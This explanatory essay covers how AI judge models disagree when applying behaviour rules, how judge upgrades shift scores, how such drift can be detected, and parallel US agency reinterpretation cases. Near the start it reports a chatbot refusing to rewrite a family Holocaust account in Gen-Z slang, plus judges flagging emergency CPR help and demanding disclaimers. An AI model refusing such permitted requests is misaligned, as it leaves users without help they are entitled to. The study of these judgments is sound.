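Claude was stricter than the other judges in some cases and more lenient in others. When a chatbot explained loan underwriting with a simplified example, Claude passed the answer and o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Another chatbot response refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang. Gemini accepted the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, but Claude ruled that the user was entitled to have family material transformed.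 Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules, not to oversights.

The judges would probably disagree less often on ordinary requests. The researchers generated these scenarios to force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice.

### Similar averages, different verdicts

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller differences between judges. It tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge's average score for a model was nearly always within 0.05 of the three-judge mean. The largest gap between two judges was a little over 0.09.

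The two findings are compatible because opposite disagreements can cancel out in an average, just as flips can. In the Model Spec test, o3 and Gemini flagged nearly the same share of responses, 35.5% and 36.5%, but they disagreed on 23.2% of all responses, about 1,158. Gemini alone flagged roughly 604 of these, and o3 alone flagged 554. *SpecEval*'s averages are enough to rank models, but they are weak evidence of whether another judge would give a particular answer the same verdict.

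Human raters did not provide a more reliable standard. Ahmed and colleagues paid three people to label 60 responses, and the kappas between pairs of raters were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. They attribute the low values to the large majority of compliant responses. If two raters each flag 5 of 100 responses and only one response is flagged by both, they agree on 92 responses, but chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only 0.16. Developers should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa. This is also a reason to be careful about treating one or two people's labels as the correct reading of a rule.

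Judges can also agree on a poor reading. Under one Model Spec rule, a chatbot should help prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. A user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool, an ambulance was coming and nobody there knew CPR. Three chatbots gave instructions, and all three judges marked every answer as a violation. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the judges followed the narrow wording at the expense of the rule's purpose. Because the judges agreed, entropy would be zero and kappa could not reveal the mistake.

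### One rule alone or the whole rulebook

*SpecEval* showed its judges one rule at a time, with examples of good and bad answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied the whole Model Spec. This choice can change verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) had six newer judges assess 500 conversations against 57 simplified Model Spec rules, presented both separately and together.

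For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates depending on whether the judge saw the rule alone or with the full set. The judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full set. In one example, a chatbot said that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw all 57 rules.

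Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict with the verdict implied by its judgments on separate rules, counting a single violation as enough to fail. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of that growth comes simply from having more rules, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers on each separate rule has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm across 57. The number of rules doesn't inflate the shift towards leniency on individual rules in this way, so that shift is the stronger result.

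Making the judges go through the rules one by one reduced the conflict for three models and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. A judge's reading of a rule can therefore drift even when nobody edits the rule or tells the judge to read it differently. Adding other rules may be enough to cause this, so anyone who adds a rule should test the old ones again.

### Discretion and the case for some ambiguity

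Writing more rules does not remove the need for judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied the latitude people and models have when choosing the better of two answers. They sorted pairs of answers by what 21 principles implied. In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, principles favour different answers. Under indifference, no principle favours either answer, so the annotator has no guidance. Adding principles can reduce indifference but tends to create more conflicts.

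Buyl and colleagues applied this to two collections of human preferences used to train chatbots. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs of answers. Where the principles agreed on one answer, the human annotators in one collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, still chose the other 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because GPT-4o decided what each principle implied and the annotators had worked without that list of principles. Some of them may have had good reasons that the list omitted. The figure does show that a published set of principles can be a poor guide to the preferences a model learns from.

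Buyl and colleagues accept that some discretion is necessary, and there are good reasons to leave some wording open. A rule against helping with fraud can cover scams invented after it was written, which a list of known scams cannot do. Open wording also lets a judge treat unusual cases differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can hide a real dispute by presenting one reading as fact. Its example is an American judge who asked a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word might cover only decorative changes to land, or it might also include practical maintenance, and a single confident answer hides the other reading.

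There is less support for the political argument that vague wording helps people compromise because each side can hope its own reading will prevail. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, looked for this effect in two large public discussions. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how much simulated readers disagreed when applying it to particular cases. More ambiguous statements did not win broader support, and they seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The result is preliminary because the readers were language models playing assigned roles.

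He and colleagues argue that the value of an ambiguous rule depends on the institutions around it. Courts explain their readings, follow precedent and face appeals, while an AI judge may silently settle the same question thousands of times during training. A developer could keep the broad wording, have several different models apply it, and send the cases on which they disagree to a person. Caputo suggests supplementing principles with human decisions about particular cases, and that person's rulings could serve this purpose. Some errors would still get through, as in the CPR case, where the judges were unanimous and so no person would have been asked to review it.

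## The same rubric under a new version of the judge

Vendors release new versions of their models every few months, and an upgrade can change how a judge applies an unchanged rubric, much as switching to a different model can.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, measured such a change on papers that researchers had submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same 183 randomly chosen papers, using the same form and instructions. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, put 62% of them on the accept side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, put 10% there. Ninety-five papers dropped off the accept side and none moved onto it. Guo kept the reviews private, so they didn't affect any submissions. But a conference that screened papers with Opus would have become much stricter without deciding to.

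Greater strictness in the newer model fits this pair, and Guo found a similar fall between two of Google's Gemini models, but newer models are not always stricter. Even where the explanation fits, it leaves out much of what changed.

### Three upgrades and 348 research proposals

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the explanation on three families of open-weight models, which let them fix the exact version of each judge. They compared Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2. Each judge scored research proposals from a fixed collection of 348, all based on real conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated their soundness and identified flaws. Zhang and Yang set aside 48 proposals as a test set, of which 12 were sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

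A newer model might score differently simply because it knows more about the subject. To check this, the researchers varied how much they told the Qwen and Gemma judges. At the first level, a judge saw only the rubric and the proposal. At the next, it also received neutral facts about the proposal, such as which datasets the project would use. At the last, it received a "certificate" of defects, for example that the proposal did not address a possible loss of theoretical guarantees. The placebo for the neutral facts was general facts about the field, and the placebo for the certificate was one written for a different proposal. The Mistral judges received certificates but no facts.

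If a difference in knowledge caused the gap between versions, giving both versions the same facts should have closed it. The facts changed the average gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, and the irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. Certificates seemed to help with Qwen but did not help in a planned repeat with Mistral. Knowledge may still matter, because the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had identified, and the certificates 29%. Zhang and Yang did not test evidence written by experts.

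The average scores moved in different directions:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Two commercial pairs also differed in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while the larger of two DeepSeek models was more lenient than the smaller one. Five pairs are too few to show which direction is more common, but they do show that newer judges are not always harsher.

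### Why "stricter" is the wrong diagnosis

Zhang and Yang describe the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to proposal $x$ as:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and $w_v$ is that criterion's weight. The offset $b_v$ raises or lowers every total equally, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score. An upgrade can change any of these parts.

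If only the offset changes, all the scores move by the same amount and the proposals keep their order. The new version can then accurately be called "stricter", and a developer can compensate by moving the pass mark. Qwen came closest to this pattern, but a straight-line correction still explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

A change in how the judge weights the criteria can reverse the ranking of two proposals. Suppose one proposal scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another scores 5 and 8. A judge that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives them 6.8 and 5.9. If the new version uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they get 5.6 and 6.8. The average falls from 6.35 to 6.2, so the new judge looks slightly stricter, but the second proposal now ranks first, and moving the pass mark can't restore the old order.

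Gemma's upgrade resembled this. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the proposals human reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they rated highest. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Gemma 4 also matched the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges did, so the upgrade was probably an improvement, but it made the new scores hard to compare with the old ones.

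When $g_v$ flattens, proposals of different quality receive the same score. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the test set. The model failed at turning its assessments into scores. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found slightly more in flawed proposals than in sound ones.

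The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% should be read with more caution. The top 30% of 300 proposals is 90 places, but only about 21 proposals had a score that differed from the common one. At least 69 places therefore went to tied proposals, and the choice among them depended on how the researchers broke ties. The old judge was also inconsistent, and 38% of its selection changed when it scored the same proposals again. In a second comparison that allowed for such noise, Zhang and Yang attributed about 14 percentage points of turnover to the Mistral upgrade, 12 to Qwen's and 35 to Gemma's. The tied scores are stronger evidence of failure than the turnover, because a judge that gives nearly every proposal the same score can't choose among them.

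The failure also depended on the prompt and the task. When the researchers paraphrased the rubric, the model gave its most common score to 65% of the 48 test proposals instead of 90%. When the same model reviewed computer code, it gave its most common score in only 31% of cases.

Guo analyzed the Opus change differently, by separating each written critique from its score. On 79 papers, the accept share fell by 51 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. Guo removed the scores and had both versions rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the accept share by 35 points on average. But when both versions rated the same critiques, Opus 5.5's accept share was 14 points higher. The remaining 30 points of the drop arose because Opus 4.6 scored papers much more generously in its full reviews than when it rated its own critiques alone.

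Part of the difference, then, was that Opus 5.5 read the papers more thoroughly. After Guo had a model rewrite the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model found support in the paper for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. But when the raters could see the paper as well as the critique, Opus 5.5 became the harsher scorer by 14 points, so strictness also played some part.

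Changing the instructions did not fix the problem. Guo told both versions that the conference accepted about 30% of submissions and that they should score accordingly, but on a sample of 24 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Their rankings were more alike than their verdicts, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers.

A newer version of the judge is not reliably better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that newer models in a family were not consistently better at judging whether documents were relevant to a search. Even where the average improved, some verdicts that had been right became wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy across successive releases of the MiniMax model.

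Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases before any upgrade. A developer should reject the new judge if it gives more than half the cases the same score or barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones. If the ranking of the cases changes more than it does in repeat runs, the developer should rescore the old cases or keep the old judge. Adjusting the scale is enough only if the ranking is stable. The trial may still understate the problem, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reached different accept decisions on 12.5% of the 48 test proposals but on 32.7% of a larger set of 220.

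### Essay scoring and the hypothesis of silent drift

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied judge upgrades where a few points can decide whether someone passes. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of the national school-leaving exam, ENEM. Sunkavalli specified the hypotheses and tests before collecting the scores.

Repeated scoring made the results more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the twelve judges met Sunkavalli's standard for consistency with a single score, and the other three needed two. But Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Averaging more scores from Sonnet 4.6 would give a more precise estimate of its average mark without bringing it closer to the human marks.

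All five version comparisons showed a shift in severity. Agreement here is a kappa statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | Change in agreement with human marks (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
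| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its pupils' average score would have fallen by 133 points even with no change in their writing.

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", meaning that an upgrade would change severity while agreement with human marks stayed within 0.02 of its old value. A developer who monitored only agreement would miss the change. The data refuted the prediction as registered. No comparison met the test for unchanged agreement, and in four of the five, agreement changed measurably. The Llama result was inconclusive.

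This null result covers five changes between openly named versions (four within a model family and one between Llama generations), on one hosting platform and one set of Portuguese essays. Agreement usually changed along with severity, but the result doesn't show that a developer would have noticed. Opus's agreement changed very little, and Llama's average fell by 71 points while its agreement may not have changed. The test also did not examine whether providers change a model without renaming it, which many readers would take "silent drift" to mean.

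To detect such changes, Sunkavalli used "canaries", 12 fixed essays that the judges scored at the start, during and at the end of the study, with temperature set to zero. A shift in these scores would have halted the work. The canaries exposed one change, which was easy to detect because all 12 requests failed after the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 partway through. They revealed no change in a working model's behaviour, so the study can't show how well 12 essays would detect one.

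A later analysis of the same data is a better guide to how many essays a developer needs to rescore. Rescoring 20 under both versions would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point Opus shift required about 100.

Separate evidence indicates that hosted models change while their names stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a hosted model. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token (a word or part of one), along with the probabilities of the most likely replies. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only unusually large jumps.

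Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and two others did not reply. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it works only where the provider reveals probabilities. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. A different reply to "x" need not mean a different verdict on an essay, so a developer has to rescore essays to find out whether the verdicts have changed.

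### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Suppose a company uses an AI judge to score its chatbot's answers every day, and the average starts to fall. The chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have become harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell these apart while answers keep arriving:

1. Before monitoring begins, the company takes a fixed set of answers that people have scored, called anchors. The judge scores them too, and the company records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
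2. At regular intervals, such as once every five new answers, the current judge rescores an anchor chosen at random.
3. A running total grows when the gap keeps departing from its original value in one direction. If the total passes a threshold, the judge alarm goes off.
4. A separate alarm watches for a fall in the scores of the chatbot's new answers.
5. If only the chatbot alarm goes off, the method blames the chatbot. It blames the judge if the judge alarm goes off first, alone, or within a set waiting period after the chatbot alarm.

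The anchors and their human scores stay the same even if the chatbot gets worse, so only a change in the judge can systematically move the gap between its scores and the human ones.

The running total works like a gambler's winnings. For a judge that has become harsher, it is:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(q_0-g_i)\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap on the latest anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $q_0$ is its original average. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. Suppose $q_0$ is 0.50, the harsher judge produces gaps of 0.45 and the bet is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the total by 1.05, so the total passes a threshold of 100 after 95 anchors. With one anchor for every five new answers, the alarm would go off after about 475 new answers.

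If the judge hasn't changed, these bets are fair and the expected total stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. Five criteria with two directions each make ten such totals, so the chance of a false judge alarm is at most 10%. This limit holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often the company checks.

That guarantee covers only one error, blaming an unchanged judge. Li's conclusion says it limits the opposite error, blaming the chatbot for a change in the judge, but the proofs establish no such limit. A harsher judge lowers the chatbot's scores too, so the chatbot alarm may go off before the judge alarm by more than the waiting period. This happened in 48 of 60 runs when Li used only 50 anchors and checked one every 20 answers.

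The method did much better with 200 anchors and a check every five answers. Li's "silent version bump" was a deliberate switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300 of 1,200 answers in each run. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed it to the product. This was a fairly easy test of attribution, because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm reacts only to falling scores.

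Li's harder test kept the same judge but told it to score more strictly. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly identified the change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but the method reports only "judge" when both have changed, so a company still has to check the product after dealing with the judge.

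The usual alternative is to repeat an ordinary statistical test, with a 5% error rate, each time a new score arrives. When nothing had changed, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs, compared with about 3% for Li's method. That reliability slows detection, and Li's method took a median of 498 answers to detect the Gemini switch. The anchors also become less useful if people revise their own standards, as human graders often do, so the company must relabel them from time to time.

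### What a record of the rubric's text would miss

A log of the rubric's text would have shown no edits when the judge was upgraded from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, or from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the standard had stayed the same. Recording the model's name would reveal those upgrades, but not a change a provider made under the same name.

The log would also omit instructions outside the rubric. Guo ran the Opus reviews through Claude Code, a program that adds its own general instructions to the prompt. Replacing those instructions with a single line cut Opus 4.6's accept share from 82% to 57% but did not change any of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. The record should therefore include the complete prompt along with the model version and settings.

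For a hosted model, even that record depends on what the provider discloses. The developer can gather independent evidence by having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases on a schedule. Human labels on those cases help show whether a change made the judge better or worse. If the rubric and the judge change together, the developer has to rescore the cases with each combination of old and new rubric and judge to separate the two effects.

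## Loan officers and e-cigarettes: agencies that changed their reading without public comment

A record of a regulation's text can miss a change of policy, and the same is true of a rubric. In 2006 the US Department of Labor told mortgage lenders that they did not owe typical loan officers overtime. In 2010 it said they did, although the passage it was interpreting had not changed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later rejected more than a million flavoured e-cigarette products, mostly for lacking a comparison that its guidance had never specifically requested. Both disputes reached the Supreme Court, and the agencies won most of what they asked for.

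### Are mortgage loan officers owed overtime?

The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay time and a half for hours beyond 40 a week, but exempts people who work in an "administrative" capacity. Congress left the Labor Department to define that term by regulation. If a loan officer whose regular rate is $30 an hour works 50 hours in a week, her employer owes her $450 for the last ten unless she is exempt.

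The department's answer changed twice, as the case history in Midpage's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* sets out:

| Date | Document | Are loan officers owed overtime? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 and 2001 | Opinion letters | Yes |
| 2004 | Revised regulation | Depends on their main duty |
| 2006 | Opinion letter | No |
| 2010 | "Administrator's Interpretation" | Yes |

Under the 2004 regulation, financial services employees generally counted as administrative if they analysed customers' finances and advised them on products, but not if their primary duty was selling those products. A loan officer does both, since she asks about income and debts, recommends a mortgage and often earns a commission when the customer signs. A 2006 letter from the department emphasised the analysis and advice, but in 2010 the department treated them as steps towards a sale and withdrew the letter.

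The second reversal is the clearer example, because the letters of 1999 and 2001 interpreted an older regulation. The department published its new reading and explained what it thought was wrong with the old one. But it presented the change as a correction of a legal error and took no public comments, so lenders argued that it had in effect amended the regulation.

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for it in 2013. The court followed its own precedent, *Paralyzed Veterans* (1997), which required an agency to hold notice and comment before significantly revising an interpretive rule, as the law firm Venable (2015) explains. The theory was that a definitive interpretation becomes part of what the regulation means, so changing the interpretation changes the regulation. Business groups pressed the same argument in a Supreme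 Court brief, asking for notice and comment before an agency reversed any definitive interpretation that people had relied on (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*).

The precedent protected the 2006 letter because it was the first definitive reading of the new regulation, even though the department hadn't sought comments on that letter either. Since a hasty first answer would have been harder to correct than to give, a cautious agency might have preferred not to give one.

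Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn*, Justice Sotomayor (2015) rejected the D.C. Circuit's requirement that agencies take public comment before significantly changing their interpretation of a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules from notice and comment. It also defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency uses the same procedure to change a rule as to make it. If the Labor Department could issue the 2006 letter without public comment, it could replace the letter without it too. Only Congress, not the courts, can require more procedure than the Act does. According to SCOTUSblog's *The Court slays the D.C. Circuit's Paralyzed Veterans doctrine*, virtually all scholars of administrative law already thought the D.C. Circuit's precedent was legally flawed.

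### What still restrains an agency that changes its reading

An agency can reverse an interpretive rule quickly, but a lender sued for unpaid overtime could still argue that the Department of Labor had misread its own regulation.

The agency must also explain the change. Courts can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Supreme Court applied that test to changes of policy. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but it needn't prove that the new policy is better. It must explain more fully if the change contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have serious reliance interests because they arranged their affairs around the old policy. A lender that set its pay scales after reading the 2006 letter could plausibly claim such an interest.

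Congress sometimes protects people who relied on an agency's earlier interpretation. Federal wage law gives employers a defence if they followed in good faith a written interpretation from the head of the department's wage division, even if the department later withdrew it. A lender that followed the 2006 letter could use this defence against a claim for overtime worked in 2008, but not for overtime worked in 2011. Sotomayor cited this protection as evidence that Congress can deal with changes of interpretation when it wants to.

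Judicial deference used to weaken these limits. When the Court decided *Perez*, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of its own regulation unless it was plainly wrong, a practice known as *Auer* deference. An agency could change its reading without public comment and then expect courts to enforce the new one, which gave an interpretive rule much of the force it supposedly lacked. Justice Antonin Scalia objected to this in a separate opinion, and White, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers*, asked whether the case signaled the end of *Auer*.

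The Court narrowed *Auer* instead. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges must first try to settle a regulation's meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation. They defer only if real ambiguity remains and the agency's reading is reasonable, reflects its official and considered position, and draws on its expertise. Judges should seldom defer to a reading that unfairly surprises people by reversing an earlier one, so courts would be less likely to defer to the 2010 interpretation today.

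*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently. Frequent reversals therefore make an agency's view less persuasive in court.

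These decisions matter less where Congress has left the judgment to the agency. If a statute tells an agency to approve whatever is "appropriate", a court will mostly ask whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, treats the Supreme Court's e-cigarette decision as a reminder of how much deference agencies still receive.

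### How the FDA graded e-cigarette applications

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the FDA must reject a new tobacco product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to weigh the smokers who might switch to the product against the people, many of them young, who might take up nicotine because of it. Congress did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

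The FDA brought e-cigarettes under the Act in 2016 and eventually set a deadline of September 2020 for applications. In the meantime it published advice for applicants and a policy on which unauthorised products it would pursue first. Two small companies, Wages and White Lion Investments and Vapetasia, applied to sell bottled liquids with names such as "Iced Pineapple Express". The FDA rejected them in 2021, and the companies complained that it had graded them by criteria it hadn't announced:

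| Subject | What the FDA had published | What it wrote in the denials |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | New long-term studies would probably not be necessary | The applicant had no randomised trial, long-term cohort study or other equally robust evidence |
| Comparative efficacy | Applicants should compare health risks with those of existing products | Applicants had to show that a flavoured liquid helped smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one |
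| Device type | Enforcement would give priority to flavoured cartridges | Flavour attracted young people across types of device |
| Marketing plans | Plans to limit young people's access were important | The FDA had not evaluated the plans |

The requirement to show comparative efficacy was the most demanding. Suppose a company randomly assigns 500 smokers to a mango liquid and 500 to a tobacco-flavoured one. After six months, 60 in the mango group and 40 in the other have stopped smoking, a difference of four percentage points that the FDA can weigh against mango's extra appeal to teenagers. A survey in which mango users say that vaping helped them quit can't supply that figure, because it doesn't show how many would have quit with the tobacco flavour. The comparison makes sense, but a company that learned of it from a rejection letter had no time to run the trial.

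In January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the companies and accused the FDA of sending them on a "wild goose chase" (Law360, *Wages and White Lion Invest v. FDA*).

### When guidance is too vague to contradict

The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that ruling in April 2025 in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The decision rested on the change-in-position doctrine, which grew out of *Fox* and later cases. Under this doctrine, a court first asks whether the agency changed an existing position. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it was aware of the change, gave good reasons for it, and considered serious reliance interests.

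The justices found that the FDA had not changed its position on scientific evidence. The agency had written that long-term studies would probably be unnecessary, but it had never promised that any particular substitute would be enough. The Act calls for "well-controlled investigations" or other "valid scientific evidence", and the denials allowed for reliable evidence other than trials and cohort studies.

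The Court also found that comparing flavours did not contradict anything the FDA had said. The justices pointed out that the Act already asks applicants to report whether a product "presents less risk than other tobacco products". That warning is weaker than it sounds, since a company could have compared its mango liquid with cigarettes and thought it had complied. The Court acknowledged that applicants might not have been able to predict the standard perfectly from the guidance, but said the FDA had no duty to issue guidance and could work out what the Act required as it decided applications.

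The companies had a better argument about device type, because the FDA's 2020 enforcement policy had singled out cartridges and they sold bottles. The Court answered that the policy had never promised to spare other products, and that even if the FDA had changed its position, it had a good reason. When it cracked down on flavoured cartridges, young people moved to flavoured disposables, which suggested that the flavour mattered more than the device. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) reports that the companies' hopes of lenient enforcement didn't help them either, because the Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

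The doctrine therefore offers most protection when an agency reverses a clear position, as the Labor Department did about overtime, and little when an agency gives a tentative answer and fills in the details later. According to *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the justices thought the Fifth Circuit had read too much into ambiguous guidance full of caveats. An agency that hedges its advice has less to explain when it settles on a strict standard, and the applicant bears the risk of guessing wrong.

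### The marketing plans that the FDA did not read

The FDA argued that any error in its treatment of the marketing plans was harmless, because reading them would not have saved the applications. It did not defend that treatment as consistent with its guidance. The Fifth Circuit had rejected the harmless-error argument because it held that a court must almost always send a flawed decision back to the agency. The Supreme Court found this too strict, since sending a case back is pointless if the error clearly had no bearing on the result, and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider.

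The Act requires the FDA to weigh a product's risk to teenagers against its benefit to adults, so a plan that kept the product away from teenagers could in principle reduce the benefit a company needed to show. The FDA accepted that this was "theoretically possible", but said no plan it had seen achieved it. It then skipped the plans in applications that lacked comparative evidence, "for the sake of efficiency".

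Most appeals courts have found the omission harmless. Judge Huie (2026) did so for the Ninth Circuit in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. The company had not identified anything in its plan that differed from measures the FDA had already judged ineffective. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2022 that the omission was not harmless, in a case where the applicant had proposed less familiar measures, including technology to trace products. The difference suggests that an applicant needs to show something new in its plan, which is a reasonable test if the agency has actually studied the usual measures.

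The two companies in *Wages* were still waiting for their answer in June 2026, more than a year after the Supreme Court ruled. A Fifth Circuit panel heard the case again that month but did not indicate when it would decide. Courthouse News' *FDA defends heightened review requirement for flavored vapes at Fifth Circuit* reports that the judges concentrated on whether the FDA should have held notice and comment, another question the Supreme Court had left open. "A million denials use essentially the same language," Judge Edith Jones told the government's lawyer. He replied that the FDA had simply decided many similar applications in a similar way, and that this was good practice.

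### Two appeals courts disagree about public comment

*Perez* doesn't settle that issue, because it concerns interpretive rules. The FDA needed public comment before adopting its standard if the standard was a legislative rule, which courts also call a substantive rule, but not if the agency developed it while deciding individual cases. Two appeals courts gave opposite answers within nine days in August 2026.

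The Ninth Circuit ruled for the FDA in *Drip More*. Huie reasoned that agencies may normally choose between writing a general rule and developing a standard case by case, and that the Act did not remove this choice. The denial affected only Drip More and took effect at once, whereas a rule applies to a broad class of people in the future. A series of decisions did not become a rule merely because nearly all applicants had lost.

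The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). It held that the standard applied to an open-ended class of applicants and left FDA reviewers no real freedom to depart from it. It also found that FDA leaders had developed the standard through internal policymaking before applying it to anyone. Companies had therefore lost their chance to comment on a decision that governed the whole industry.

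The judges relied partly on two internal memos from October 2022 about menthol. The FDA had earlier written that menthol raised "unique considerations" and that it would handle menthol applications separately. In July 2022, a new director of its tobacco centre told staff scientists to treat menthol like other flavours. According to one of the October memos, the scientists' office reconsidered "on its own initiative". Whichever account is right, an internal decision made the standard for menthol stricter while the statute stayed the same. The FDA added the memos to the court record only after its first filing. The episode fits the definition of interpretive drift better than the overtime dispute does, because the Labor Department announced its new reading.

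Both courts considered the same pattern in the FDA's decisions and drew opposite conclusions. Drip More's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that the FDA had approved the products in all ten cases where applicants offered comparative evidence. Huie took this to show that the requirement was not a disguised ban. The Fifth Circuit took similar approvals to show that the comparison decided which applicants won approval, as a binding rule would.

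Each court is partly right. The FDA was flexible about how a company could prove the point. In both cases it looked at the applicant's customer survey and explained why it fell short, which is hard to reconcile with the Fifth Circuit's description of reviewers ticking a box. But the FDA insisted on a comparison between flavours. Drip More argued that it shouldn't need one because its evidence suggested that minors weren't using its products. It cited about 650 online sales with no buyer under the legal age, and national surveys in which no underage respondent named its brand. The FDA had still required the comparison, and the court found neither piece of evidence persuasive because teenagers often get e-cigarettes from friends.

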